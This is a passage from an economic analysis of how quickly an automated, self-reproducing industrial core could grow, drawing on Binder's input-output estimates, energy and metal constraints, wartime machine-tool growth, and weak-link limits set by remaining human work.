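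Lee also asked whether a lack of workers limits chip production, since most routine jobs in a plant are probably automated already. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more plants, not from running each one faster. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that the main obstacle might be know-how that is hard to transfer. The equipment shortage in 2026 suggests another obstacle, because new plants would have to wait for their machines even if AI could staff them all.

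Lee's thought experiment is harsher than what a core would face while it bought its chips, because the people who make them would still be at work. It is a better guide to what would happen if the core tried to make its own chips. In one way the core would then be worse off than Lee's survivors, who at least have plants that used to work.

### Very small chip plants

Several people have made chips without a multibillion-dollar plant. In 2018 Sam Zeloof, then a student, made a simple circuit in his parents' garage. By 2021 he had made chips with about 100 transistors and features about as wide as those in Intel's first processor, from 1971. He used restored second-hand equipment and bought his wafers and chemicals. He showed that patterning chips can be simple, but not that a core could make them without the industry that supplies those materials.

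Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology has gone further with Minimal Fab, a set of machines each about 30 centimetres wide. They process wafers only half an inch across, which travel in sealed containers, so the building doesn't need a clean room. They project the circuit pattern directly from a computer, which avoids the cost of making masks. The machines have produced working circuits with features of around a thousandth of a millimetre, fine enough for a 1980s microcontroller.

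However, it would take nearly 600 half-inch wafers to match the area of one standard wafer, and the same circuit takes up far more area when its features are larger. Makers of research devices and special sensors can accept this because they may need only a few hundred chips. A core that made thousands of machines a year, with 100 to 200 chips in each, would need a great many sets of small chipmaking machines, or somewhat larger machines. That is less of an obstacle for the core than for an ordinary company, because building machines is what it does best. It would still have to buy wafers and pure chemicals at first.

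Such a plant could not make AI chips, but it could protect the core if its supply of simple chips were cut off. Suppose that simple chips account for 3 cents of each dollar of output in the hypothetical core that grows at 40 percent a year, and that making them costs four times as much as buying them. Growth would fall to about 29 percent. The core would do better to buy chips while it could, but making them would still let it grow much faster than if it were limited by a chip supply that grows 7 percent a year.

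## How fast could such a core grow at most?

Binder estimates that an economy that needed no human workers could double its output about every 14 months using the production methods of American industry in 2017. It would have to reinvest everything and make all its own inputs, including chips and electricity. Methods better suited to cheap robot labour might cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, while giving up fossil fuels could lengthen it towards two years.

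### Hours and costs

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses official American statistics for the terms of the growth equation. Input-output tables for 2017 list the materials that each of 398 industries uses up. Other accounts record the equipment and buildings that industries own and how quickly each type wears out. Binder adds the public roads, waterworks and power systems that industry relies on, raising total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The fastest steady growth rate is the eigenvalue that solves the equation.

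Binder's estimate also depends on how many hours factories run each week, because a plant that runs longer makes more with the same machines. The invented core without wages or robots needs 80 cents of capital per dollar of yearly output. If its machines ran twice as long, it would need only 40 cents. Growth would rise from 40 to 90 percent a year if machines wear out with age, or to 80 percent if they wear out with use. Binder assumes that they wear out with age. Assuming that they wear out with use would lower his growth rate for factories working around the clock by only about 2.5 percentage points.

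The table gives the yearly growth rate as he adds each cost. "Emergency hours" means working around the clock, with pauses for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.

| Costs included | Current hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
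| Construction and delivery lags as well | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

These are continuous rates, so growth at 0.59 multiplies output by 1.8 in a year. At emergency hours, output doubles in 10 months if labour is free and in 14 months if all the costs are included.

By Binder's figures, the robots and computing that replace a worker cost about 8 percent of that worker's wage, so they slow growth only a little. To account for mining and energy becoming more expensive, he assumes that mines and oil and gas fields will need twice as much capital per unit of output.

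Running hours affect growth more than all these costs together. In the bottom row, going from current hours to every hour of the week more than doubles growth. Binder expects an automated economy to run between emergency hours and every hour. His emergency figures come from a Census Bureau survey of how much manufacturers could produce. The survey doesn't cover construction, the largest industry in his fast-growing economy, so he uses statistics of working hours for it.

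American industry doesn't seem unusually good at reproducing itself. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using current hours and coarser tables with 45 industries. He considers the figures for Britain and Ireland unreliable and leaves them out. The other rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which means doubling every 15 months. The American rate by this method is also 0.54.

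So a quirk of American statistics probably doesn't explain the result, though the comparison can't reveal a fault in the method, since Binder used the same one for every country. Germany ranks last, which is odd for a country that builds so many machines. High wages may have led its factories to use more expensive equipment, or its statisticians may value capital differently. Binder expects China to score somewhat higher than the rich countries, but he found no reliable data.

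### Why delays matter more when growth is fast

A two-year delay between committing steel to a factory and opening it matters little in an economy that grows by 2 or 3 percent a year. But an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year becomes almost five times as large in those two years, and the same steel could have gone into machines that multiplied in the meantime.

Binder explains the effect with a model of a single industry. Each unit of capital makes *a* units of new capital a year, and new capital takes τ years to enter service. The capital that enters service today is therefore the output of the smaller stock that existed τ years ago. If the stock grows at rate g, its size back then was e^(−gτ) times its present size, which gives:

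g = a × e^(−gτ)

Solving this for a delay of half a year shows how the loss increases:

| Growth rate without delay | With a half-year delay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 5% |
| 0.79 | 0.59 | 25% |
| 2.00 | 1.13 | 43% |
| 4.00 | 1.71 | 57% |

Doubling the machines' reproduction rate from 2 to 4 would raise growth by only about half. A core that already grows quickly would therefore gain a lot from shorter building times.

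Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders use materials gradually, so the average wait between using materials and finishing the factory is about half the construction time. Binder's growth rate of 0.59 assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Growth would still be fast if construction took much longer. With an average wait of two years for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, the rate would be 0.48, compared with 0.66 for a six-month wait for buildings. Neither of these two rates accounts for more expensive mining and energy.

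He later gave each industry its own delays, including the three months that an advanced chip spends in the plant and the time that smelters and refineries need to start up. This changed the result only slightly. But he counts only production time, not the time buyers spend waiting for their orders to be started. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, but customers may wait years for one. Leaving out this wait is reasonable for an economy in steady growth, where transformer factories expand along with everything else, but a new core would have to wait like other buyers.

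### Metals, oil and electricity

Fast growth would use up the best ores and oilfields sooner. For most metals, this would barely slow growth. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Together these increases would lower growth by about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy.

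Copper is the bulk metal most likely to limit growth. Mined ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take roughly another 800 million tons. By the time the economy was ten times its present size, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15 percent copper. At around 0.1 percent, copper stops forming separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that doubled every 14 months would grow tenfold in about four years, so it would have to replace much of its copper with aluminium fairly soon.

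Oil would run short earlier. About half of the world's recoverable oil has been used, and Binder estimates that a third of that half, or 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. Doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels that remain, and growing to five times its present size would take more than remains. Gas and coal would last much longer, but burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

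The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity from other sources. Binder's growth rates for this, using projected 2030 costs, include robots and computing but not lags:

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Present mix, with oil and gas five times as expensive | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

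In Binder's main calculation, more expensive mining and energy lower the growth rate only to 0.70, so the calculation doesn't include the full cost of going electric. It has an average lag of about three and a half months. Putting the same lag into the one-industry formula lowers the solar rate from 0.45 to about 0.40, which gives a doubling time of 21 months. That agrees with a later article in which Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one. Even this may be optimistic for solar power, since Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of batteries were far too few for a reliable supply.

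Electricity is such an obstacle because power systems take a long time to produce as much energy as went into building them. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* measures this delay as the energy payback time. A solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days, which limits how fast an economy powered by such panels can grow.

Binder calculates that today's large solar plants need about 1.6 years to generate the electricity that goes into reproducing them, directly or indirectly, while machine-tool makers need only 29 days to produce the machine tools that go into reproducing their industry. A core that made all its own electricity would therefore spend far more effort on power plants than on lathes. For the same reason, a young core can grow faster if it owns fewer industries, as long as it can buy cheap power.

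Better power systems could change this. Binder sketches solar panels that last one year instead of 25 and contain very little material. The system, including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. It could double in about 16 days if we also count the factories that make it and the delays in building them. But the design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the 16-day figure is a limit for energy alone. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and chips might hold growth back more because their supply chains are longer.

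### Why 1947 methods do well

In his revised calculation, Binder considers which methods manufacturers would choose if robots did the work and capital could double in a year. He estimates a maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months.

Older methods do well when labour is cheap because most progress in manufacturing since 1947 has replaced workers with equipment. That raises output per worker, but also the capital needed per ton of steel. Binder compares a 1947 mill that employs 50 people with a 2017 mill that employs five but has far more machinery. At 8 percent of a human wage, 50 robot workers would cost about as much as four people, so the older mill would have a small wage bill and less capital to reproduce. In the American tables, the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

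The 1947 economy had no robots or computers, so nobody could bring it back unchanged. Binder therefore lets producers choose among methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017 for up to 97 goods that he considers comparable. A producer that chooses a 1972 smelter must also use 1972 construction methods and 1972 law firms, but all robots and computers come from 2017.

The table gives some of the results. All of them assume that building times fall to the shortest yet demonstrated and that nobody has to wait for permits.

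| Methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods without offices, driver's cabs and other things for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, plus better management, shorter-lived equipment and more robot labour | 1.28–1.41 | About 6 months |
| Old or new methods for the most comparable goods, without things for people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old or new methods for all 97 goods, plus better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | About 5 months |

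Binder is less sure about three of these changes than about removing things for people, and the evidence for them is indeed much thinner:

- **Management.** The best tenth of plants make at least 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. He assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap, based on a study of American factories, and splits the gain evenly between saving labour and saving everything else.
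- **Shorter-lived equipment.** If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so nearly all of the machine's useful life comes when it hardly matters. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner make sense in principle. But the AI model Claude estimated how far each kind of equipment could go in this direction, with no measurements behind the estimates.
- **More robot labour in place of equipment.** Economists have measured how factories respond to small changes in wages. Binder applies their results to a 92 percent fall.

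The comparisons with the past also become less reliable as he adds more goods. A ton of aluminium is much the same in any year, but for many machines he has to compare inflation-adjusted dollar values.

Energy is a more serious problem, since the estimated doubling time of four to eight months doesn't account for more expensive oil or the switch to electricity. In a related calculation that left out things made for people, replacing fossil fuels with today's solar plants cut the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 per year. That would bring the doubling time back to about 17 months, and the old methods wouldn't help much unless there were also a faster way to build power plants.

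Feynman's estimate of five weeks for his Autofac depends mainly on making machines smaller, which none of these calculations consider.

### Two rougher estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar used two shorter calculations in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and both gave a doubling time of about one year. They describe the paper as a rough research note.

One way to estimate how fast the core could grow is to divide the capital of American manufacturing by the value it adds each year, meaning its sales minus the materials and services it buys. Davidson and Hadshar give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added for 2022, which suggests that the capital could double in about two years. Both amounts should be in trillions, but this doesn't change the doubling time because both are off by the same factor. Opportimes, a trade publication, lists Commerce Department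 figures that put the value added at $2,650 billion, and FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* gives $2,280.7 billion in 2017 prices. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* puts the fixed assets of hotels and other accommodation alone at $579 billion in 2022, so all of manufacturing can't have had only $5.4 billion.

Dividing one number by the other gives a slightly crude estimate of two years. If factories reinvested continuously, the doubling time would be 0.69 times as long, or 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, it would be about 1.8 years, close to the original estimate.

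Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for human labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of producing capital. This would slow growth, but they expect running factories day and night to outweigh it. Better management by AI might make factories two to four times as productive, which brings their estimate of the doubling time down to a year or less. Their calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturing. Including power stations would lengthen the doubling time, because they need a lot of capital for what they produce.

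Their other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. They assume that it does six times as much work as an American manual worker, who earns about $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and AI directs it well. The robot would then earn back its price in five months. Building new robot factories quickly is expensive, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI engineering might halve that.

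This estimate deserves less weight, as Davidson and Hadshar say. It values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became common. A robot can also earn back its price faster than an economy can double. Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy he describes takes at least ten months to double when working emergency hours, because factories, mines and power stations have to double too.

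The agreement on about a year is weaker support than it seems, because the estimates are not fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of capital and value added, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his own work. Davidson and Hadshar are also more cautious about the transition as a whole, expecting the first doublings to take "on the order of a few years."

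They expect growth to speed up after that as producers gain experience. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. They use animals to suggest an eventual limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. However, an industrial core would also have to smelt copper and build power stations, which animals don't need to do.

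### American machine tools in the Second World War

American machine-tool makers came close to these rates with human workers. A wartime article reposted as *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013) puts their output at $145 million in 1938 and about $750 million in 1941. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* cites the builders' association's figures of $450 million for 1940 and $775 million for 1941, and its forecast of $1.5 billion for 1942.

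That forecast seems to have been roughly right. In December 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, said makers had over a billion dollars in unfilled orders and would need nine months to fill them, according to Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942). That implies output of at least $1.3 billion a year. The board also said production was fifteen times that of 1939. This doesn't fit, because it would put 1939 output around $100 million, well below the figure for 1938.

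Growth from $145 million to $1.3 billion in four years means doubling about every 15 months. This is close to Binder's 14 months, but here the growth came from adding workers and from makers of printing presses and hoists switching to machine tools. The industry employed about 20,000 people in 1938 and 100,000 in 1941, and each worker produced about $7,500 of machine tools a year in both years. The sums are in the dollars of the time, so some of the growth may be inflation.

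The case is still useful evidence about the machines, because factories making lathes and mills increased their output ninefold in four years with ordinary technology, even though most of the new tools went to arms makers. If robots could have done the work of the extra 80,000 people, a shortage of workers would not have limited growth.

The whole economy grew much more slowly than the machine-tool industry. According to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, industrial output tripled between 1939 and 1944, doubling about every three years, while gross national product rose by 52 percent. Machine-tool makers could grow faster because they drew steel, power and workers from the rest of the economy. Similarly, a small core could buy electricity from power companies whose owners accept modest returns, and for a time grow faster than an economy that had to build its own power stations. Binder's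 maximum would apply once the core had outgrown its suppliers.

The war also shows how long it can take for machine tool orders to lead to finished goods. Time magazine reported in 1942 that the weapons then in use came from plants that had opened in 1941 with machine tools ordered in late 1940. Even after four years of rapid growth, customers still faced a nine-month wait.

### What the estimates take for granted

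Binder's tables are in dollars, but growth depends on physical quantities such as tons of steel and numbers of machines. This is a smaller problem than it looks. If the price of iron doubled in Sraffa's economy, every entry for iron would change, but the maximum growth rate would still be 25 percent. Binder argues that the American tables are detailed enough to follow the physical quantities closely. His example is Wassily Leontief, who used such tables in 1945 to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percent. This is limited support for Binder's argument, because Leontief was forecasting an economy not very different from the one he had measured, while machinery in Binder's fast-growing economy has 16 times its present share of output.

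Averaging across industries is a bigger concern than measuring in dollars. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds a maximum rate of 0.79 with 398 industries and 0.71 with 71, so coarse tables tend to make growth look slower. Even finer tables would not necessarily give faster growth, because the capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, and each of the 398 gets the average for its group. That average can hide a product that needs exceptionally expensive factories.

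Chips are the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. One commenter thought that expanding the production of advanced chips could plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling the economy's capital, but that it probably wouldn't prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips were a small share of the capital and that producers could make up for long building times by expanding capacity more. He added that he had not investigated chips in detail and might have missed a problem hidden within a larger industry. His argument works for an economy that is already growing steadily, but it is much weaker for the first few doublings, when the extra chip plants would not yet exist.

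The main calculation assumes fixed proportions, so it probably underestimates growth. The revised calculation lets the proportions vary, but it relies on a guess about how producers would respond to prices nobody has seen.

A few quick doublings could use as much copper as people have mined so far, so history is a poor guide to whether raw materials would limit growth. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that they had never done so before, and that more labour and capital would help people gather more of them. Binder's estimates for each metal are a better way to answer that argument.

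The calculations also don't allow for management getting worse as growth speeds up. The official tables record what average companies used in 2017, so they include ordinary waste and mistakes, but those companies mostly ran old plants that people had spent years debugging. If the economy grew at 0.59 a year and a tenth of its capital wore out each year, half of its capacity would be less than a year old. In an economy growing by 2.5 percent, the share would be about 12 percent. If every new plant managed only half its planned output in its first year, the fast economy would lose about a quarter of its output and the slow one about 6 percent. Standard designs and AI that learns from every earlier plant could shorten this start-up period, but Binder's main calculation effectively assumes no such period beyond the construction lag.

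*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) makes the broader criticism that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." Binder's rates do assume that machines can already do all the work, so they are not evidence about whether the last human jobs will disappear. They are good evidence that shortages of metal and ordinary building times would not limit growth to a few percent a year.

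## Does the work that stays human cap the core's growth?

If some jobs always need humans, growth is limited. Suppose a factory needs 100 hours of human work for each lathe, and machines take over 95 of them. The same staff can then build at most 20 times as many lathes, because each one still takes five hours of human work.

Suppose machines take over a share x of the work, and the remaining human work has to grow in proportion to output. A fixed workforce can then raise output to at most 1/(1 − x) times its old level. Automating the first 30 percent of the work raises this limit to 1.43 times the old level, while going from 95 to 99 percent raises it from 20 times to 100 times.

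Programmers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. If 5 minutes of a 100-minute program are spent on steps that must run one after another, the program will always take at least 5 minutes, however many processors share the rest.

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, Barak applies the ceiling to national output. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so automating all of it would add about 2 percent. Automating all cognitive work, which makes up 30 percent of the economy, would add a little over 40 percent, or about 3.5 percent a year over a decade.

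The essay also gives a formula for machines of finite speed, taken from the economist Benjamin Jones's work on automating research. If people keep a share ρ of the tasks and machines are λ times as productive as people at the rest, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ). With ρ at 5 percent and λ at 10, the gain is 6.9-fold, compared with 20-fold if the machines were infinitely fast.

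Barak lets x change over time. In one scenario the human share of an industry's tasks halves every six months, so it falls from a half to 1/32 in two years and the ceiling rises from 2 to 32. Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive, partly because companies are slow to adopt what AI can already do. anithite accepts the arithmetic too, at least for the early stages, so the disagreement is about which work belongs in x.

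### Weak links and cost disease

Economists reach a similar ceiling by asking how well one kind of work can replace another. Suppose 50 people make machines, 50 people cut hair, and the public wants one haircut for every machine. If the machine makers become ten times as productive, 91 people end up cutting hair, and output of both goods rises by 82 percent. Another tenfold improvement in machine making adds only 9 percent. Haircuts also become more expensive relative to machines, because barbers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. This rise in relative price is called Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

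Few goods have to be combined as strictly as that. The elasticity of substitution measures how far buyers shift towards something that has become cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.3, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of a task leads producers to use about 3 percent more of it relative to other tasks. When the elasticity is below 1, an unlimited supply of one task still yields only limited output. Economists call the scarce tasks "weak links".

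Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of 0.3. They calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of spending and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the formula matches the one in Barak's essay. At an elasticity of 0.3 the gain is smaller, and automating a third of the economy raises output by less than a fifth.

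The gain is so small because everyone in the remaining jobs carries on as before and nobody joins them. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) summarises a task model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which the freed workers can move to the remaining tasks. Each time the number of human tasks halves, twice as many people can work on each one. The table compares the results for an economy where people initially do all the tasks and each task takes an equal share of the work. It assumes that machine work is free and unlimited.

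| Share of tasks automated | Simple ceiling, 1/(1 − x) | Elasticity 0.3, nobody changes jobs | Elasticity 0.3, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 720 |

At 95 percent automation, the ceiling is 20 times higher if people can change jobs than if they can't, so the weak-link argument depends partly on whether they can retrain.

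Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. By their estimate, at least 87 percent of the later growth in productivity would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. These figures are shaky because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the 87 percent falls to 57 percent.

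In the model's projections, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if machines keep improving at individual tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in the past. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every essential task. If people must always do some of those tasks, growth eventually falls back to around 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

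Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to a later version of the model, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is mostly right for a core, which can build more power stations if electricity is scarce but can't produce more human workers. But the post also predicts that robots will match a typical human worker by around 2030, which a growth model can't confirm or rule out.

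### Whose work counts?

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single kind of output, which people can consume, invest or spend on research, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows the production of machine tools as much as it slows anything else. That simplification is reasonable for forecasting average incomes, but it removes the distinction anithite's argument depends on, between work that is needed to make more machine tools and work that isn't, such as teaching kindergarten.

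Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines make more machines without human help, while consumer goods and services still need people. If a 10 percent increase in machines raises consumption by 4 percent, and the stock of machines grows by 40 percent a year, consumption might grow by about 14 percent a year. If machines are a poorer substitute for people in services, consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive, but the stock of machines keeps growing.

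Mookherjee and Ray (2022), in *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, likewise make self-replication one of their conditions for sustained growth and apply it to the production of robot services. They also require some households to be patient enough to keep investing.

The core's ceiling therefore depends on the human work in its own dependency chains. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that seems likely to stay human for decades, and they make a useful test:

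- Caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport are not inputs to a lathe, a motor or a steelworks.
- Negotiating a delicate business deal might be, since the core has to buy chips. But a contract for a million chips need not take much longer to negotiate than one for a thousand.
- Rewiring a renovated building is very close to the installation and repair work that robots find hardest, though a new factory can have simpler wiring.

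Lawyers and doctors don't limit the core either, unless it uses more of their time as it grows. If every new mine needs new permits and court cases, lawyers' hours have to be counted. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) names another weak link that clearly matters to a core, the ASML machines that print advanced chips.

Binder accepts that cost disease will make human services expensive relative to manufactured goods. He denies that this would stop physical production from expanding, so he measures growth in physical output instead of GDP. If a core's output rises tenfold while its prices fall by 90 percent, its sales in dollars don't change. Computing partly fits this pattern. Jones shows that its share of the American economy has stayed below 5 percent since 1985, even though computers are everywhere, because their prices fell so quickly. Average incomes could therefore grow slowly,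 as weak-link models predict, while the number of machine tools doubled every year or two.

The core's supply chains reach a great many industries, but an industry can supply the core without all its human work growing in proportion. For example, a quarry that sells sand to the core's foundry may also employ a guide for school visits, whose job doesn't grow with sales of sand.

An older dispute is about who would want so many machines. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for growth above 30 percent a year, arguing that once AI workers can replace people, more output pays for more AI workers, which produce still more output. The think tank FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies that if owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outstrip consumption and profits would collapse. A collapse in profits might persuade owners to stop investing,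 but it wouldn't limit what a given number of workers can produce.

FAI also points out that machines can already pour coffee, yet cafés in Washington pay people more than $17 an hour to do it because well-paid customers want human service. This example supports the graph argument, because some jobs stay human to satisfy customers' preferences, and a steel mill doesn't need human service to make steel.

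### Counting the hours in a machine

To find the core's human share, we need the labour content of its products, including work at suppliers and at the suppliers' suppliers. An invented example with two industries shows how to calculate it:

- Making one machine takes 100 hours of work in the machine factory and 2 tons of steel, and wears out a tenth of a machine.
- Making one ton of steel takes 5 hours of work at the mill and a tenth of a ton of steel, and wears out a hundredth of a machine.

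The machine factory contributes 100 hours. The steel and the worn-out equipment took another 20 hours to make, and the inputs to those took about 5 more. Each further round of inputs adds less, and the total settles at about 127 hours.

Suppose robots take over every job in the machine factory but none at the steel mill. Each machine would still take nearly 13 hours of human work, a tenth of the original amount. The same total workforce could therefore produce only ten times as much, and only if most of the former machinists became steelworkers.

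For hundreds of industries, the calculation uses the tables from the growth equation. Let l be the list of hours that people work directly per unit of each good, and v the list of labour contents. Each good's labour content is its direct hours plus the labour content of the materials and equipment it uses up, so

v = l + v(A + dB), which gives v = l(I − A − dB)^(−1)

The inverse on the right adds up all the rounds. Official input-output tables are in dollars, so l would be the hours worked per dollar of each industry's output. A growing core also needs workers to make the extra equipment for its expansion. The simplest way to count all its labour is to multiply each industry's output by its direct hours per dollar and add up the results.

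National averages can understate the human work that would remain. A table might show very little labour per dollar of electrical equipment even though people still wind one product, such as a large transformer, by hand. The tables can also overstate the remaining work. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* gives the example of cooks who make a mining company's staff lunches. Their work counts towards the ore's labour content but disappears along with the miners' jobs.

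The labour content also includes work at outside suppliers, but the core doesn't have to find those workers itself. If a machine tool contains $2,000 of chips, and half of that pays for labour at $50 an hour, the chips take 20 hours of work. A core that made 750,000 machine tools a year, as many as the controllers made worldwide in 2025, would need the equivalent of 7,500 full-time workers at its chip suppliers and the companies that supply them. That is a small number for a world industry, so human work at chipmakers would limit the core much later than human work in its own plants.

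### The hours have to keep falling

A core's total human work is its output multiplied by the hours of work per unit. If the workforce is fixed, hours per unit must fall as fast as output grows, so a core that doubles its output every year must halve its hours per unit every year. If it starts at 1,000 hours per machine, it can use only 31 hours per machine after five years, about one hour after ten, and three and a half seconds after twenty.

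Slower growth makes the condition easier to meet, but it is still hard. The hypothetical core that grows by 40 percent a year must cut its labour hours per unit by 29 percent a year. At Binder's doubling time of 14 months, the cut is 45 percent a year. If the workforce grows, hours per unit can fall more slowly.

Manufacturing has never come close to this over a long period. Siemens's Amberg factory raised its output about 20-fold with roughly the same number of workers, which cut its hours per unit by about 8 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti's estimates imply that the share of tasks people do fell by less than 2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. A core would need AI to break sharply with that record, first by greatly reducing human work and then by reducing it further for as long as the core kept growing.

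Economists' task models give much the same condition. Trammell and Korinek show that output can grow exponentially if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If production needs tasks in fixed proportions and capital is plentiful, halving the remaining human tasks each year lets output double each year.

The same condition applies to Feynman's Autofacs, and whether they could meet it depends on the kind of human help they need. Design work per machine falls as more machines are built. The commenter who had worked in automated machining guessed that a system able to make almost any metal part would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by excellent engineers, and that a self-reproducing system would take more. If it took 10,000 years, or about 20 million hours, the design work would average 20,000 hours per machine over the first thousand machines and 20 hours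 per machine over a million.

It is less certain whether fault-finding would cap growth. Even if people have to solve each problem only once, as Feynman hoped, more machines will run into rarer problems. If each doubling of the number of machines turned up the same number of new problems, say 500, a core that doubled every year would need people to solve that many each year, and a fixed staff could cope. If the total number of problems grew with the square root of the number of machines, each doubling would bring 41 percent more new problems than the last, so the staff would have to grow, though more slowly than the core. Feynman had no data to show which pattern to expect, and nobody else seems to have any for a factory of this kind.

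Physical work doesn't shrink in either way, since the ten-thousandth worn bearing takes as long to replace as the first, even if everyone knows how to do it. So repairs, though only a small part of all labour, could cap the core's growth.

### Binder's one task in twenty

Binder argues that a few tasks that still need people would limit growth less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. He expects engineers to have automated it by then. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* makes the same point about construction. If automation cut the labour needed for a given amount of building to a tenth, the existing workforce could do ten times as much.

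Binder's figure of 20-fold growth is the simple ceiling for 95 percent automation, so the two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what happens as the economy grows. In a weak-link model with slow automation, the ceiling holds the economy back for decades. Binder expects the economy to grow 20-fold before the ceiling limits it, which would take five years at his doubling time of 14 months.

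A small core could keep growing for much longer, because it can also recruit. One that starts with 1,000 staff and can eventually hire 100,000 can expand its workforce 100-fold. Together with the 20-fold fall in human work per unit of output, that allows output to rise 2,000-fold, which is 11 doublings and takes nearly 13 years at the same pace. An automated economy that already employs everyone who can do the remaining work cannot extend its growth by hiring.

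However, some tasks take longer than others. If the one task in 20 that people still do takes twice as long as the average task, they do a tenth of the work and output can grow only tenfold. The tasks that resist automation may well be slow ones. Repairs in cramped places, for example, are hard to automate and also take people a long time.

Retraining makes a bigger difference. Suppose five of 100 workers are electricians, and machines take over all the work except the electrical work. If none of the other 95 can learn it, output can't grow, because the five electricians are as busy as before. If 19 of them learn it, there are 24 electricians and output can rise 4.8-fold. Output can reach 20 times its old level only if all 95 learn it. The most output can grow, as a multiple of its present level, is the number of people able to do the remaining work divided by the number that present output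 requires.

The time it takes to train workers also matters. If an electrician needs a four-year apprenticeship, a core that doubles every 14 months will be almost 11 times larger by the time the first apprentices qualify. Whoever runs the core would have to train enough electricians for its future size, and persuade people to learn a trade that the core's engineers are trying to automate.

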